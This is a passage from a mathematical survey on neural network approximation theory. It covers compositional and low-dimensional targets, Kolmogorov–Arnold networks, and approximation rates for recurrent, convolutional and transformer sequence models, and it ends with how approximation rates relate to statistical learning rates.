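| Error | Numbers in seven two-variable tables | Numbers in one eight-variable table |
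|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,575 | 390,625 |
| 0.01 | 157,500 | 3.9 × 10^13 |

Halving the error multiplies the budget by 4 with the tree and by 256 without it. If the functions have r bounded derivatives instead of one, the exponent is r/2 with the tree and r/8 without it. ReLU networks achieve the exponent r/2, up to a logarithmic factor, because we can approximate each hᵢ with the bump construction and connect the seven networks in the same tree.

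The tree targets are a small part of all functions of eight variables, so some method should achieve a faster rate. But a linear method cannot exploit the tree. The cosines in Barron's lower bound belong to the tree class after scaling, since h₁ to h₆ can form weighted averages of the inputs and h₇ can apply a cosine to a weighted average of its two inputs. In the mean-square norm, linear combinations of any m fixed functions therefore still have a worst-case error of at least a constant times m^(-1/8). This bound does not apply to the seven tables because composition is not linear. Adding the tables of two trees entry by entry does not add the functions they compute.

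The constant depends on how much the stages magnify errors. If each stage can double a change in its inputs, the three levels give an error of (1 + 2 + 4)δ = 7δ, and 30 levels give about 10⁹δ. This growth, which occurs in Telgarsky's repeated tents, does not appear in the exponent.

### Data on low-dimensional sets

The number of input variables can also overstate the difficulty if the data occupy only a small part of the cube. Photographs of one object on a turntable may consist of 3,072 numbers each, but if only the angle varies, they lie on a closed curve. We can describe the size of such a set by its *Minkowski dimension*, which is d if the number of cubes of side δ needed to cover the set grows roughly like δ^(-d) as δ shrinks. This dimension is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a smooth surface, and it need not be a whole number.

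Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, combine this idea with composition. For a target of smoothness s whose inputs lie on a set of dimension d, fully connected ReLU networks of width N and depth L have an error of order

(NL)^(-2s/d),

with a slightly larger depth if L is much larger than N. The number of coordinates does not appear in the exponent. The factor 2 comes from packing many digits into each weight, as in bit extraction.

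A grid in D coordinates with K cells per side has K^D cells, but only about K^d of them contain possible inputs. The difficulty is finding the right entry without numbering all K^D cells. Nagler and Langer project the occupied cells onto a line so that they stay apart, and store their positions and the Taylor coefficients in the digits of the weights. Earlier constructions for such sets used very wide, shallow networks with few connections, or had slower rates.

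Real data rarely lie exactly on such a set, and even slight noise in every coordinate raises the Minkowski dimension to D. The theorem can still apply to noisy data because it uses the number of cubes only at the scale ε^(1/s). For a target with bounded slope and an error of order 0.01, noise of up to about 0.003 per coordinate is small enough not to matter. But the constants depend on D, and Nagler and Langer note that constants in results of this type typically grow exponentially with the dimension. With 3,072 coordinates, the exponent alone gives no realistic estimate of the network's size.

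For a composition, the component with the largest ratio d/s determines the rate. A component with ten inputs and smoothness 20 has ratio 1/2, so it limits the rate less than one with two inputs and smoothness 1, which has ratio 2. All components must have smoothness at least 1, or small errors could grow too much from one stage to the next. In the binary tree, the error is of order (NL)^(-s), compared with (NL)^(-s/4) for a general function of eight variables with the same smoothness. If the eight inputs lie on a smooth curve, the inputs of every component also lie on a curve that is smooth except for possible corners and crossings, and the rate improves to (NL)^(-2s).

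### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The faster rates depend on the smoothness of the components. Composition alone does not restrict the target, because by Kolmogorov's superposition theorem every continuous function can be built from continuous functions of one variable by addition and composition. *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (KANs), which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced, are a good test of this. In a KAN, each connection applies its own trainable function of one variable, usually a spline, and the neurons only add the results.

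Mukherjee and Talukdar present the approximation theorem of Liu and colleagues. Suppose f exactly equals a KAN whose one-variable functions all have k + 1 continuous derivatives. Replacing each of these functions with a spline of degree k on a grid of G intervals gives a uniform error of at most C·G^(-(k+1)). For the usual cubic splines, k = 3, so doubling the number of intervals divides the bound by 16, whatever the number of inputs. The proof replaces one layer at a time and adds up the errors. The constant C depends on f and its decomposition, so it may also depend on the number of inputs.

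Kolmogorov's theorem does not supply the smooth decomposition that this requires, since its one-variable functions are generally not smooth. More layers can help. For example,

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

is a KAN with three layers, whose functions are squares, sines and an exponential. Two layers may not be enough if all the functions have to be smooth.

The assumption must exclude many smooth targets. Suppose every function of ten variables with four bounded derivatives had a smooth decomposition of the same shape, with the same bounds on its components. A KAN with cubic splines could then encode each function in b bits with an error of about b^(-4), up to logarithmic factors. By metric entropy, no encoding of the whole class can achieve an exponent above 4/10, so some of these functions have no such decomposition.

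If the target has a smooth decomposition, a ReLU network can use it too. The network can approximate each one-variable function with about ε^(-1/(k+1))·log(1/ε) weights, using the construction with bumps, and can compute the sums exactly. This matches the KAN's rate, with exponent k + 1, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent is therefore independent of the number of inputs because of the target's structure, and this independence is not evidence that KANs are more efficient.

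Later theory has not established a general advantage either. Mukherjee and Talukdar mention a 2025 result by Kratsios and Furuya that KANs with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, approximate functions in Besov spaces at the optimal rate when the error is measured in a weaker Besov norm. They add that no one has yet rigorously and comprehensively compared KANs with standard networks in both rates and number of parameters. Even if the exponents are equal, the constants could differ considerably at practical sizes.

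## How do recurrent, convolutional and attention models compare?

The targets so far had a fixed number of inputs. A *sequence model* turns a sequence of inputs x(t), such as sound samples or the words of a sentence, into a sequence of outputs y(t), each of which may depend on much earlier inputs. The three main families of sequence models are all universal, but their approximation rates depend on different features of the target.

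Most of the theory deals with targets that are linear, work the same way at all times, and are *causal*, meaning that no output depends on later inputs. Under mild technical conditions, such a target has the form

y(t) = ρ(0)x(t) + ρ(1)x(t − 1) + ρ(2)x(t − 2) + …

The *memory function* ρ(s) gives the weight of the input from s steps ago. If ρ(s) = 1/7 for s = 0 to 6 and 0 otherwise, the target is a seven-step average. If ρ(5) = 1 and all other values are 0, the target delays the sequence by five steps. A linear model has its own memory function ρ̂, which has to approximate ρ. When all inputs lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible output error is the sum of |ρ(s) − ρ̂(s)|. When the squares of the inputs add up to at most 1, the largest error is the square root of the sum of |ρ(s) − ρ̂(s)|².

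### Universality of sequence models

A *recurrent network* stores a hidden state of m numbers and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the current input. A *temporal convolutional network* computes each value in a layer from a few values in the layer below, at fixed distances in time. A *transformer* uses *attention*, which computes for each position a weighted average over all positions, where each weight depends on the contents of both the position being computed and the position being averaged. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

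The survey by Jiang and colleagues collects the density theorems. Over unlimited time, recurrent networks are universal for targets with *fading memory*, meaning that inputs that differ only in the distant past produce nearly equal outputs. A similar condition is enough for convolutional networks. Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that transformers with a small fixed width and enough layers can approximate any continuous target on bounded sequences of a fixed length. The inputs need a *position encoding*, which marks each input's place in the sequence, because otherwise reordering the inputs would only reorder the outputs.

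The proof for transformers builds a lookup table. A stack of attention layers gives every position of every possible input sequence its own number, and a deep stack of feed-forward layers then replaces each number with the required output. According to the survey, transformers do not generally operate this way, since networks made only of attention layers degenerate quickly. Other proofs choose the weights so that a transformer imitates a convolutional network, but there is little evidence that transformers do this in applications.

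The survey adds an imitation of its own, based on Kolmogorov's superposition theorem. For a sequence of τ numbers, a version of the theorem writes any continuous output as a sum of 2τ + 1 terms Φ(φ₁(x(1)) + … + φ_τ(x(τ))), with different functions in each term. Two transformer layers are enough to approximate this:

1. In the first layer, set the attention output to zero. The position encoding lets the feed-forward network apply a different φ at each position.
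2. In the second layer, set the weights that compare positions to zero. Attention then gives all positions equal weight and only computes a sum.
3. The second feed-forward network applies the functions Φ and adds the results.

This transformer is universal although its attention never compares two inputs. Its universality therefore cannot explain what attention is good for.

### Linear recurrent networks

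A linear recurrent network has no activation function. In continuous time, its memory function is ρ̂(s) = c·e^(Ws)U, where U maps the input to the state, W determines how the state evolves, and c maps the state to the output. If W has m different eigenvalues, ρ̂ is a sum of m exponentials, and those with complex eigenvalues oscillate.

Zhong Li and colleagues proved a Jackson-type theorem for these networks. Suppose that ρ and its first r derivatives decay faster than e^(−βs). For inputs between −1 and 1 with d coordinates, the error is then at most

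C·d·γ / (β·m^r),

where C depends only on r, and γ measures how large ρ and its derivatives are once we factor out the exponential decay. The rate comes from polynomials, as we can see by changing the variable:

1. Let u = e^(−βs/(r + 1)). As s runs from 0 to infinity, u runs from 1 down to 0, and the powers u, u², u³, … are decaying exponentials in s.
2. The decay assumption ensures that ρ/u, as a function of u, has r bounded derivatives on [0, 1].
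3. By Jackson's theorem, some polynomial P of degree m − 1 approximates ρ/u with an error of order m^(-r).
4. Then u·P(u) is a sum of m exponentials, and the integral of |ρ − u·P(u)| over all s is at most (r + 1)/β times that error.

The exponentials depend only on β and r, so only their coefficients need to be chosen to fit the target. In this sense, the theorem describes a linear method.

The memory of many targets decays more slowly. If ρ(s) falls like s^(−1−ω) for some ω > 0, the simplest approach is to ignore ρ(s) beyond some time T. This leaves an error of order T^(−ω), so an error of ε requires T of order ε^(−1/ω). Li and colleagues derived a network size of the same order and called its growth the *curse of memory*, because 1/ω plays the role of the number of inputs in the curse of dimensionality. With ω = 0.1, halving the error multiplies this size by 1,024.

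The size is an upper bound only, as the survey points out, and for a pure power law it is far too high. The function (1 + s)^(−1.5), for which ω = 0.5, is an average of exponentials:

(1 + s)^(−1.5) = (1/Γ(1.5)) ∫ λ^0.5 e^(−λ) e^(−λs) dλ, over all λ > 0,

where Γ is the gamma function. Replacing the integral with a sum over λ = e^(−12), e^(−11), …, e² leaves a total error of about 0.008. Fifteen exponentials are therefore enough for an error of 0.01, while ε^(−1/ω) is 10,000. In general, the number of terms needed in this construction grows only like (ln(1/ε))²/ω.

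These 15 exponentials have decay times from about 0.14 to 160,000, which may be hard to find by training. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Investigation of Sequence Modeling Theory using Controllable Memory Functions*, tested this on LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what enters and leaves the state, using sums of exponentials as targets. For smaller models, the loss rose as the decay times spread further apart, but it did not change systematically with the number of exponentials.

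The converse for linear recurrent networks holds only partially. If such networks converge to a target together with its derivatives, and some technical conditions hold, the target's memory must decay exponentially. The conditions are essential because sums like the one above converge to a power law and its derivatives. As terms are added, the slowest decay rate in these sums tends to zero, and the conditions must rule out such cases. The theorem therefore does not show that linear recurrent networks are always inefficient for slowly decaying memory.

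### Dilated convolutions

In a *dilated* convolutional network, the distance between the combined values grows from layer to layer. With filters of length 2, layer k computes

hₖ₊₁(t) = aₖhₖ(t) + bₖhₖ(t − 2^k), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1,

so K layers reach back 2^K − 1 steps. This network has one *channel*, meaning one sequence of values per layer, and no activation function. Its memory function is a product with one factor for each binary digit of s. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so with three layers ρ̂(5) = b₀a₁b₂. The 2K weights determine all 2^K values of the memory function.

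With two layers, one channel can match the four values ρ(0) to ρ(3) exactly only if the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (ρ(0), ρ(1)) and (ρ(2), ρ(3)) has rank 1. Otherwise, the smallest possible error is the matrix's second *singular value*. If we write a matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices in the most efficient way, its singular values are the sizes of those matrices. For K layers, the values of ρ form a *tensor*, a K-dimensional table with two entries in each direction. Extra channels allow sums of rank-1 tensors, so the relevant complexity measure is how close the memory is to a low-rank tensor.

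Jiang, Li and Li (2021), in *Approximation Theory of Convolutional Architectures for Time Series Modelling*, proved density and the first rate of this kind. Their error bound depends on the number of channels M through K·M^(1/K) − K, which shrinks as the network gets deeper. With 100 channels, it is 18 for two layers and about 5.8 for ten, so the bound on this part of the error can get worse with depth. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Forward and Inverse Approximation Theory for Linear Temporal Convolutional Networks*, separated the two effects. Their bound on the squared error, for filters of length 2, is

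C₁·g(M) + C₂·f(2^K).

The functions g and f are chosen rates that decrease to zero. C₁ is finite if the tensor's spectrum, a list of coefficients that generalises singular values, decays at the rate g. C₂ is finite if the sum of ρ(i)² over all i ≥ s decays at the rate f. Each extra layer doubles the reach, so if ρ falls like a power of s, the error from the cut-off falls exponentially with depth.

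Jiang and Li also state a converse, in which an error bound of this form for all M and K implies both kinds of decay. For the cut-off this is clear, because the network's memory is zero beyond its reach. For the spectrum the converse is too strong. A network with two channels and three layers can compute y(t) = x(t − 1) + x(t − 2) + x(t − 4) exactly:

1. The first layer outputs x(t) and x(t − 1).
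2. The second layer passes on x(t) and computes x(t − 1) + x(t − 2).
3. The third layer delays x(t) by four steps and adds it to the other channel.

The spectrum of this target has three coefficients of size 1, so keeping only two would leave a squared error of 1. Channels that exchange values can achieve a lower error than this kind of truncation, so the approximation rate can be fast even when the spectrum decays more slowly.

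### A delay of 2^K steps

The convolutional network needs few weights to delay a sequence by N = 2^K steps. The first K layers pass their input on unchanged, and one more layer shifts it by 2^K. A delay of 1,024 steps takes 11 layers, one channel and 22 weights. The survey gives K layers instead of K + 1, but K layers of length-2 filters can delay the sequence by at most 2^K − 1 steps.

For recurrent networks, the survey uses an inequality by Peter Borwein and Tamás Erdélyi. If u(t) = c₀ + c₁γ₁^t + … + cₘγₘ^t, then

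m ≥ t·|u(t + 1) − u(t)| / (2·max|u|),

where the maximum covers the times from 0 to 2t + 2. The memory function of the delay is 1 at t = 2^K and 0 one step later, so m must be at least 2^(K−1), or 512 for a delay of 1,024 steps. If u may be wrong by 0.1 at each step, at least 373 terms are still necessary.

The inequality applies to exponentials that do not oscillate, but an argument from linear algebra covers every linear recurrent network:

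1. Make an N × N table with the entry ρ(i + j − 1) in row i and column j. For the delay, it has N ones along one diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. For a network with m units, the table of ρ̂ has rank at most m. The squared differences between the two tables therefore add up to at least N − m.
3. Each value of the memory function appears at most N times in a table, so the sum of |ρ(s) − ρ̂(s)|² is at least 1 − m/N.

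For inputs whose squares add up to at most 1, a recurrent network needs at least 1,014 units to reproduce an input 1,024 steps later with an error of at most 0.1. With 1,024 units it can reproduce the input exactly, by storing the last 1,024 inputs and shifting each one by one place at every step.

The recurrent network has a much smaller advantage on exponential memory. It represents ρ(s) = 0.999^s exactly with one unit. A convolutional network needs only one channel, with weights 1 and 0.999^(2^k) in layer k, but it needs enough layers to cover most of the memory. Thirteen layers, with 26 weights in total, bring the error below 0.01.

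### Attention and pairwise coupling

Unlike attention, an *encoder–decoder* model made of two recurrent networks has to compress the past into a fixed-size state, because the encoder passes only N numbers to the decoder. If the target outputs the last 1,000 inputs in reverse order, any linear summary of fewer than 1,000 numbers loses information. The relevant measure is the singular values of ρ(t, s), the weight of input s in output t. The survey's bound for linear encoder–decoders contains the sum of the squares of all but the first N singular values.

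In their paper on transformers, Jiang and Li apply singular values to attention in a nonlinear model with one layer and one *head*, a single set of attention weights. They prove that every continuous target on sequences of fixed length with position encoding has the form

y(t) = F(Σₛ w(t, s)·f(x(s))),

where the weights w(t, s) are proportional to exp κ(x(t), x(s)) and add up to 1 for each t. The functions F and f act on one position at a time, while the *coupling* κ compares two positions.

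A transformer computes κ as an inner product of two vectors with m_h components each, so it can only represent sums of m_h products φ(u)ψ(v). Some useful couplings need very few products. For example, κ(u, v) = −c(u − v)² favours positions with similar contents. Expanding the square gives −cu² + 2cuv − cv². The term −cu² is the same for every position s, so it cancels when we normalise the weights, leaving only the two products 2cuv and −cv².

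Two products are also enough to represent a delay of N positions. We can encode positions as evenly spaced angles on a circle and set the coupling to c times the cosine of the angle between positions s and t − N. In a sequence of 2,048 positions, c must be about 1.1 million to give the correct position 99% of the weight. The attention dimension m_h can therefore stay small, but the scores must become very large.

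For a general coupling, the singular values determine how well m_h products can do. If they fall at least as fast as k^(−α), with α > 1/2, Jiang and Li bound the error by a constant times

C₁/m_h^(2α−1) + C₂·m_h^(β+1)/m_FF^β.

Here m_FF is the budget of the feed-forward networks and β is their approximation exponent. C₁ measures the singular values, and C₂, which can grow with m_h, measures how hard F, f and the functions in the coupling are to approximate. With β = 1/2, doubling m_h requires at least eight times the feed-forward budget to keep the second part of the bound from growing. The exponent 2α − 1 is the rate at which the *squared* error of the coupling falls. The theorem is about the unsquared error, for which one would expect α − 1/2 from the singular values alone.

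Jiang and Li also trained Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. As they increased the attention dimension m_h, the singular values of the attention scores settled into a stable pattern, and the training error fell like m_h^(−0.27). At this rate, halving the error requires an attention dimension about 13 times as large. The singular values decay, which supports the idea that the coupling in real tasks has low rank. The exponent is weaker evidence for the theorem, because training error also depends on optimisation, and these transformers have many layers and heads.

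### Reordering and mixing the inputs

The two complexity measures predict opposite weaknesses for transformers and recurrent networks. A transformer treats positions only as labels, so a fixed reordering of the inputs leaves the complexity measures unchanged. The same reordering can make an output depend on inputs that a recurrent network has not yet received. If a filter mixes neighbouring inputs and its weights have total size at most 1, the bound on the recurrent complexity measure does not get worse, but the rank of the coupling can increase.

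Jiang and Li tested both changes on the target with memory function e^(−s). They describe the reordering as a permutation of the values e^(−s), which moves large weights to distant inputs, and they used a random filter for the mixing. The mean squared errors were:

| Target | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
| Reordered | 3.6 × 10^-2 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
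| Original | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
| Mixed | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 2.4 × 10^-4 |

Mixing raised the transformer's error about tenfold and barely changed the recurrent network's. On the original target, the recurrent network's error was about 200 times smaller than the transformer's, so neither model is better in general. On real data, a fixed reordering slightly lowered a transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 98% to 96%, and its score for English–German translation, from 26.85 to 25.91, although the theory predicts no loss.

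### The number of attention heads

Practical transformers have many heads per layer. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that combine D features of a sequence. Each feature is the smallest value of some function over a large set of positions. For example, the sum of a sequence's maximum and minimum has D = 2. Such targets are dense in the continuous functions on sequences of fixed length.

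With D heads, each head can find one feature. A one-layer transformer then needs at most a constant times ε^(−γ) parameters to reach an error of ε, where γ describes how well feed-forward networks approximate the functions involved. The exponent γ does not depend on the sequence length T, although the constant may.

With s < D heads, the number of parameters is at least of order ε^(−k), where

k = (T/4 − s − D + 1)/((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

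and n is the dimension of each head. For the maximum-plus-minimum target with one head of dimension 2 and T = 128, k is 6.5, so halving the error multiplies this lower bound by about 90. The proof finds two sequences whose targets differ by at least 3ε but whose attention outputs differ only by order ε^(k+1). The feed-forward network must therefore be extremely steep. The theorem limits every weight to size 1, so the network can become steep only by adding neurons. With unlimited weights, a few neurons could be just as steep, and the argument would not give a parameter count.

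The bound is uninformative for short sequences. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and D = 33, k is positive only for sequences longer than 16,772. One head can also replace many if its dimension is at least the total number of inputs, since it can then copy the whole sequence to the feed-forward network.

In experiments with D = 4, the error of one-layer transformers grew with sequence length when they had fewer than four heads, but hardly depended on length when they had four or more. Yu and colleagues saw similar transitions at about 12 heads in a two-layer model for text retrieval and about 10 in a four-layer model for images. However, they inferred D for these two tasks from the transitions, so these results do not test whether the transitions occur at the predicted value. They conjecture that a model with L layers of h heads each needs L·h to be at least D for efficient approximation.

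### Deep transformers and Hölder classes

We can give an approximation rate for deep transformers if we treat the whole sequence as one list of D = dL inputs, where L is the number of positions and d is how many numbers each position holds. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) covers standard transformers with residual connections and targets with Hölder exponent a between 0 and 1. For an error of ε in the mean-square norm, on the order of ε^(−D/a) transformer blocks are enough, and at least on the order of ε^(−D/(4a)) are necessary when the width is fixed.

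The upper bound again comes from a lookup table. Feed-forward layers round the input to a grid, a single attention layer gives each position of each grid sequence a distinct code, and further feed-forward layers replace the codes with the target's values. With q grid points per coordinate, the guaranteed gap between codes shrinks roughly as exp(−q^(4D)), so telling the codes apart may take far more digits than storing the q^D values. The construction proves that one attention layer is enough, but its rate does not depend on any temporal structure in the target.

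The lower bound uses the VC dimension, which is at most of order B⁴ for a transformer with B blocks of fixed width, but only of order B², up to a logarithm, for comparable ReLU networks. He and colleagues expect a sharper bound on the VC dimension of transformers to raise the lower bound to order ε^(−D/(2a)). The upper bound also improves when a single position holds all D inputs and its embedding is wide enough, because the feed-forward layers can then copy the deep ReLU networks with exponent 2a/D, which need only about ε^(−D/(2a)) layers.

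Both bounds suffer from the curse of dimensionality, as do those for other models on these classes. For ten positions with ten numbers each and a = 1, halving the error multiplies the upper bound by 2^100 and the lower bound by 2^25. Better rates require assumptions such as a low-rank coupling or a few separate features.

### Nonlinear recurrent and convolutional networks

The exact memory conditions for recurrent and convolutional networks apply to linear models, but some nonlinear recurrent networks also have approximation rates. If the target comes from a stable hidden system whose functions satisfy a condition like Barron's, the error is of order m^(-1/2). *Echo-state networks*, whose internal weights are random, come close to this rate on a bounded time interval, but the required smoothness grows in proportion to the length of the interval and the number of input coordinates. As of their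 2023 survey, Jiang and colleagues knew of no rates specific to LSTMs or for convolutional networks with nonlinear activations in this setting.

*State-space models* such as S4D consist of linear recurrent layers with nonlinear functions between them. A single layer is a linear recurrent network, so the theorems above apply to it, including the lower bound for delays, but they do not apply to the whole stack.

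For nonlinear models the best evidence comes from experiments. In the 2025 study of controllable memory functions, Jiang and colleagues trained an LSTM, S4D, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer on targets of the form

y(t) = tanh(Σₛ ρ(s)·tanh(x(t − s))).

They made the memory progressively harder by slowing its decay, lengthening a delay, or shifting an oscillating Airy function so that more of its values mattered. The table shows the typical increase in loss from the easiest to the hardest setting, as a fraction of the loss at the easiest. An entry of 1 means the loss doubled.

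| Memory | LSTM | S4D | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.58 | 1.6 | 31 | 12 |
| Power law | 2.0 | 1.2 | 43 | 27 |
| Delay | 1.3 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^5 | 0.9 | 409 |
| Airy | 1,390 | 18.5 | 10.1 | 81 |

The results for delays agree with the linear theory. The recurrent models' losses rose by factors of at least 100,000, while the convolutional network's loss only about doubled. The text of the study also describes the transformer as stable on delays, but its loss rose about 400-fold. That figure is very uncertain, since its standard error is larger than the figure. The transformer's results are not directly comparable with the others because its sequences had 128 steps and theirs had 1,024. Because the table measures sensitivity, a model that does badly at every setting can have a low entry.

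The convolutional network's difficulty with exponential memory is harder to explain, because an exponential has tensor rank 1 however slowly it decays, and the network's ten layers covered the whole sequence. The study proposes a different complexity measure, which sorts the values of ρ by size and adds up the squares of all but the largest. This measure rises with the loss and gives an upper bound on the error. For an exponential, however, the bound can be far above the best possible error of a linear network, so the difficulty may come from training or from the two tanh functions.

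Recurrent models did best with one layer on exponential and power-law memory, but they needed at least three to avoid severe deterioration on delays and Airy functions. Together, k layers can reach back about k times as many steps as one layer. Feeding an LSTM's output into a convolutional network also helped on delays, reducing the relative increase in loss from about 2 × 10^7 for the LSTM alone to 252, although the convolutional network by itself had an increase of only 0.9 in the main comparison.

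## Do good rates carry over to learning from data?

An approximation rate describes the best model of a given size, but training has to find a model from finitely many examples. If we know only that the target has r bounded derivatives, good approximation rates lead to the best possible learning rates. Networks also approximate some other target classes very quickly, but no algorithm can learn those classes at a comparable speed.

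### Three parts of the error

Suppose we have n data points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let R(g) be the squared error of a model g, the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over new inputs x. With a budget of m, three models matter:

- g_best has the smallest squared error of all models within the budget.
- g_fit has the smallest average squared error on the n data points.
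- g_trained is the model that the training algorithm returns.

The squared error of the trained model is then exactly

R(g_trained) = R(g_best) + [R(g_fit) − R(g_best)] + [R(g_trained) − R(g_fit)].

Here R(g_best) is the squared approximation error, R(g_fit) − R(g_best) is the *estimation error*, and R(g_trained) − R(g_fit) is the *optimisation error*. A larger budget reduces the approximation error but usually increases the estimation error. The optimisation error can be negative, because an algorithm that stops early may fit less of the noise.

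### Balancing approximation and estimation

Suppose we fit f(x) = x on [0, 1] to n noisy observations at evenly spaced inputs, using a model that is constant on each of m equal cells. The least-squares fit in each cell is the average of its data. The squared approximation error is 1/(12m²), and because each average covers n/m data points, noise with variance σ² adds σ²m/n. With 10,000 data points and σ = 0.1, five cells are too coarse and give a root-mean-square error of 0.058. With 5,000 cells, each average covers only two data points, and the error is 0.071. The error is smallest with 55 cells, at about 0.009.

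For targets with r bounded derivatives and d inputs, a linear method with m terms has a squared approximation error of order m^(-2r/d). Fitting m coefficients to n noisy data points adds an estimation error of order m/n. Up to a constant factor, the sum

m^(-2r/d) + m/n

is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at m = n^(d/(2r+d)). The squared error is then of order n^(-2r/(2r+d)).

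Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method, linear or not, has a better exponent for the whole target class. We can see why from the family of bumps used earlier for lower bounds:

1. Divide the cube into N^d cells and place a bump of height about N^(-r) in each, with an unknown sign.
2. About n/N^d data points fall in each cell. Averaging them leaves noise of order √(N^d/n).
3. If the bumps are no higher than this noise, any method will get the signs of a fixed fraction of them wrong. Its error in the mean-square norm is then of order N^(-r).
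4. The two heights are equal when N is about n^(1/(2r+d)), so the error is at least of order n^(-r/(2r+d)). Squaring this gives Stone's rate.

The same balance works for any approximation exponent p, as long as the estimation error is of order m/n. The unsquared error then falls like n^(-p/(2p+1)):

| Approximation exponent p | Learning exponent p/(2p + 1) | Budget growth to halve the error | Data growth to halve the error |
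|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/12 | × 1,024 | × 4,096 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | × 4 | × 16 |
| 1 | 1/3 | × 2 | × 8 |
| 10 | 10/21 | × 1.07 | × 4.3 |

Whatever factor the budget must grow by to halve the error, the data must grow by four times that factor. A better approximation rate helps a great deal when p is small, but the learning exponent never reaches 1/2, so halving the error takes more than four times as much data however large p is.

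For classes of smooth functions, noise is the only reason why learning is slower than approximation. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, determined how the best possible error depends on the noise level. For r bounded derivatives it is of order

n^(-r/d) + (σ²/n)^(r/(2r+d)),

as long as the second term is below 1. In the example with 10,000 data points, the two terms are 0.0001 and 0.01, so noise dominates. With exact data only n^(-r/d) remains, which is the approximation rate with n in place of m.

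### Learning without a rate

If we know only that the hypothesis class is dense, we can still choose a budget such as m = √n. Both errors then tend to zero as n grows, the approximation error because m grows and the estimation error because m/n = 1/√n. The method therefore converges for every target, a property called *universal consistency*. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) credits Drews and Kohler with proving it in 2024 for deep networks with more parameters than data points, trained by gradient descent.

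But consistency does not guarantee a given accuracy after any fixed number of data points. By the lethargy theorem, the approximation error alone can fall as slowly as we like, and every other learning method has the same problem. Luc Devroye proved this for classification, where a method predicts a label of 0 or 1. Suppose there are K equally likely inputs, and we fix the label of each by tossing a coin. After n data points, the method has seen at most n of the inputs, and it labels the others correctly half the time on average. Its average error rate over all labellings is at least (1 − n/K)/2, so some labelling gives an error rate at least that high. With K = 100n, that is 49.5%, even though the labels contain no noise.

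This argument uses a different problem for each n, but Devroye's theorem shows that a single problem can be hard for all n. For every learning method and every sequence ε₁ ≥ ε₂ ≥ … that starts at 1/16 or lower and tends to zero, there is a noise-free classification problem on which the method's expected error rate is at least εₙ for all n. A learning rate, like an approximation rate, therefore always depends on an assumption about the target.

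### Learning rates for networks

The estimation error of a ReLU network depends on its depth as well as its number of weights. Tang uses a theorem by Max Farrell and coauthors about the network that fits the data best. With W weights and depth L, its squared error is at most a constant times

W·L·log W·log n/n + the squared approximation error.

The usual bound on the VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers is of order W·L·log W. If the depth grows only logarithmically, the balance between approximation error and estimation error is the same as for linear methods, up to logarithmic factors, and the network reaches Stone's rate.

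Very deep networks do not improve on this rate, even though their approximation exponent is 2r/d. Their depth is proportional to W, so the sum to balance is about W^(-4r/d) + W²/n. This is the earlier sum with W² in place of m, and its smallest value is again n^(-2r/(2r+d)). Bit extraction makes the network smaller but does not reduce the amount of data needed.

An approximation theorem that uses too many weights can also weaken a statistical guarantee. Farrell and coauthors obtained a squared-error rate of only n^(-r/(r+d)) for fully connected networks because they converted a wide, sparse network into a fully connected one with far more weights than necessary. Tang replaced only this step with the narrower construction described earlier and obtained Stone's rate up to a factor of (log n)⁴. With ten inputs and r = 5, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the unsquared error takes 16 times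 as much data under Tang's bound and 64 times as much under the older one.

Compositional targets can be learned faster than Stone's rate for general functions of d inputs. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that sparsely connected deep ReLU networks can learn compositional targets at a rate determined by the hardest component. For the binary tree with eight inputs and components of bounded slope, the squared error falls like n^(-1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For general functions of eight variables with bounded slope, it falls like n^(-1/5). Halving the unsquared error therefore takes about 16 times as much data for the tree and 1,024 times as much for general functions. Schmidt-Hieber also showed that standard *wavelet* methods, which combine fixed local waves of different widths, cannot match the networks on some compositional targets. If the target has this structure and training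 finds a good fit, the approximation rate is a good reason to prefer a deep network.

*Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression* (Lai and Sun, 2026) gives the corresponding result for transformers on smooth targets. If each sequence has D numbers in total and the target has smoothness r, the transformer that best fits n examples has a squared error of order n^(-2r/(2r+D)), up to a factor of (log n)². This is Stone's rate for D inputs. With ten positions of ten numbers each (D = 100) and r = 1, halving the unsquared error takes about 5 × 10^30 times as much data.

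The transformer in the proof is also unlike a practical one. Only its feed-forward blocks grow with n, while the number of attention parameters stays fixed. That number can be enormous. For inputs of ten positions with ten numbers each, and target functions of bounded slope, the first attention layer has about 1.6 × 10^49 heads. The theorem shows that transformers have no worse an exponent than other methods on smooth functions, but it gives no reason to choose them over splines.

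An optimal rate can also be slow. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (Kawata and Suzuki, 2026) treats a context as a mixture of documents, each described by a probability distribution over its contents. A query picks out the document that determines the answer. Under strong smoothness assumptions, the best-fitting transformer has a squared error of about exp(−(log n)^(a/(a+1))), up to constants in the exponent, where a > 0 measures the smoothness. No method achieves a better order in the exponent, yet this error falls more slowly than any negative power of n.

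### Fast approximation and slow sampling

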